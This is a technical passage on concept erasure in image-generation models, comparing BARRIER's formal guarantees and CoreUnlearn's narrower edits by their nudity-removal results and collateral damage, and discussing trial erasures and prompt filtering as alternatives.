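To find the largest possible change in a protected box, BARRIER uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose an edit adds $2z_1-z_2$ to a layer's output, and a protected box has $z_1$ between 1 and 3 and $z_2$ between 0 and 4. The change then ranges from $2-4=-2$ to $6-0=6$. BARRIER penalises the sum of the squares of these two extremes, which here is 40. Reducing this penalty limits the change at every point in the box, including points that no known prompt produces. Other terms penalise changes that affect all activations equally and changes in directions where the target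 varies little.

A second theorem extends a weaker limit beyond the boxes. For an activation whose coordinates along the target's main directions are $z_i$, measured from the target's average, the part of the change that comes from those directions is at most

$$\max_i\frac{|z_i|}{w_i}\;\sqrt{\frac{2\mathcal{L}}{\lambda}},$$

where $w_i$ is the width of a protected box in direction $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the total penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. An activation twice as far from the average may change twice as much.

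These guarantees have gaps. In two dimensions, eight boxes surround the target's box, and BARRIER directly protects only two of them, at opposite corners. With more dimensions, it directly protects a much smaller share, and everything else has only the weaker limit. A neighbour whose activations fall inside the target's box also gets no direct protection, although this kind of concept is most at risk. The limits also apply to each layer separately, and later layers can amplify a small change.

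BARRIER can run without any retained data by giving the protected boxes a fixed width. In the nudity experiments, however, Miksa's team used 800 pictures of clothed people as well as 800 unsafe pictures. The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX. FID and CLIP scores are computed using COCO captions.

| Model | Exposed body parts detected | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, original | 743 | 14.10 | 31.34 |
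| Stable Diffusion 1.4, BARRIER | 17 | 16.61 | 30.39 |
| FLUX, original | 605 | 21.32 | 30.87 |
| FLUX, BARRIER | 171 | 31.11 | 30.84 |

BARRIER erases concepts strongly, but it has the worst FID of all the methods compared on each model. Miksa and colleagues point out that FID picks up any shift in overall appearance, even when pictures still match their prompts, and the CLIP score on FLUX supports this. Still, BARRIER changed ordinary pictures more than several methods that have no formal guarantee. Its guarantee limits the worst change inside a layer, and that limit can be too loose to keep the final pictures the same.

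### Narrowing an erasure, or declining it

An editor can also reduce the damage by removing less of the target concept. *CoreUnlearn* (Zhao, Zhang and Yin, 2026) tries to remove only the part that makes the concept recognisable. It takes the difference between the model's predictions with and without the target's name and trains a small network to split it into four components. The network learns which components change with the starting noise and which change with the text embedding. CoreUnlearn then alters the component that depends on the text but not on the noise, and stops when that component has moved by a set amount.

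Its retain list contains only the empty prompt, so all the object classes used to test preservation were unlisted. After the team erased one Imagenette class at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a classifier recognised the other nine classes in 87.8 per cent of their pictures, down from 90.5 per cent before erasure, and the erased class in 9.4 per cent. None of the seven earlier methods kept more than 84.5 per cent of pictures of the other classes recognisable, whether or not they protected the empty prompt. Most Imagenette classes have little in common, however, so these results give little evidence about whether concepts closely related to the erased one are preserved.

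The editor controls the trade-off between erasing the target and preserving other concepts by choosing when to stop. In the nudity test, the original model's images contained 815 exposed body parts. The narrower edit reduced this to 227 and lowered classifier accuracy on ImageNet objects from 54.9 to 53.6 per cent. Doubling the permitted change reduced the count to 80 but lowered accuracy to 52.1 per cent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that prompts designed to bring the target back can still defeat their method, which makes it unsuitable where people are likely to use such prompts.

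An editor can estimate the entanglement coefficient from the original model, so it gives a rough warning of the likely damage before they choose how much to erase. But the estimate also needs a list. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* starts with ten plausible neighbours for each target and keeps those whose activations are closest. Adding candidates can raise the measured overlap but never lower it. A high estimate is therefore a reason for concern, while a low one may only mean that a heavily overlapping neighbour was left off the list.

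Evidence that overlap itself causes damage is also limited. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) studies this by varying how a model is trained while keeping the data and the erasure algorithm fixed, but acknowledges that this may change other properties of the model along with the overlap.

A trial erasure on a copy of the model is slower but directly measures the damage to the concepts most likely to be affected and to a random sample of other prompts. If the damage is too great, erasing a more specific target may be enough, such as one cartoon cat instead of all cats. A gate can also restrict when the edit applies. A company that runs the model on its own servers can instead leave the weights unchanged and filter prompts and pictures. This avoids damaging unlisted concepts inside the model, though the filter may block some harmless requests. Filtering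 isn't reliable for a model that anyone can download. The editor then has to decide whether removing the target is worth the measured damage and the risk of further damage that the trial missed.
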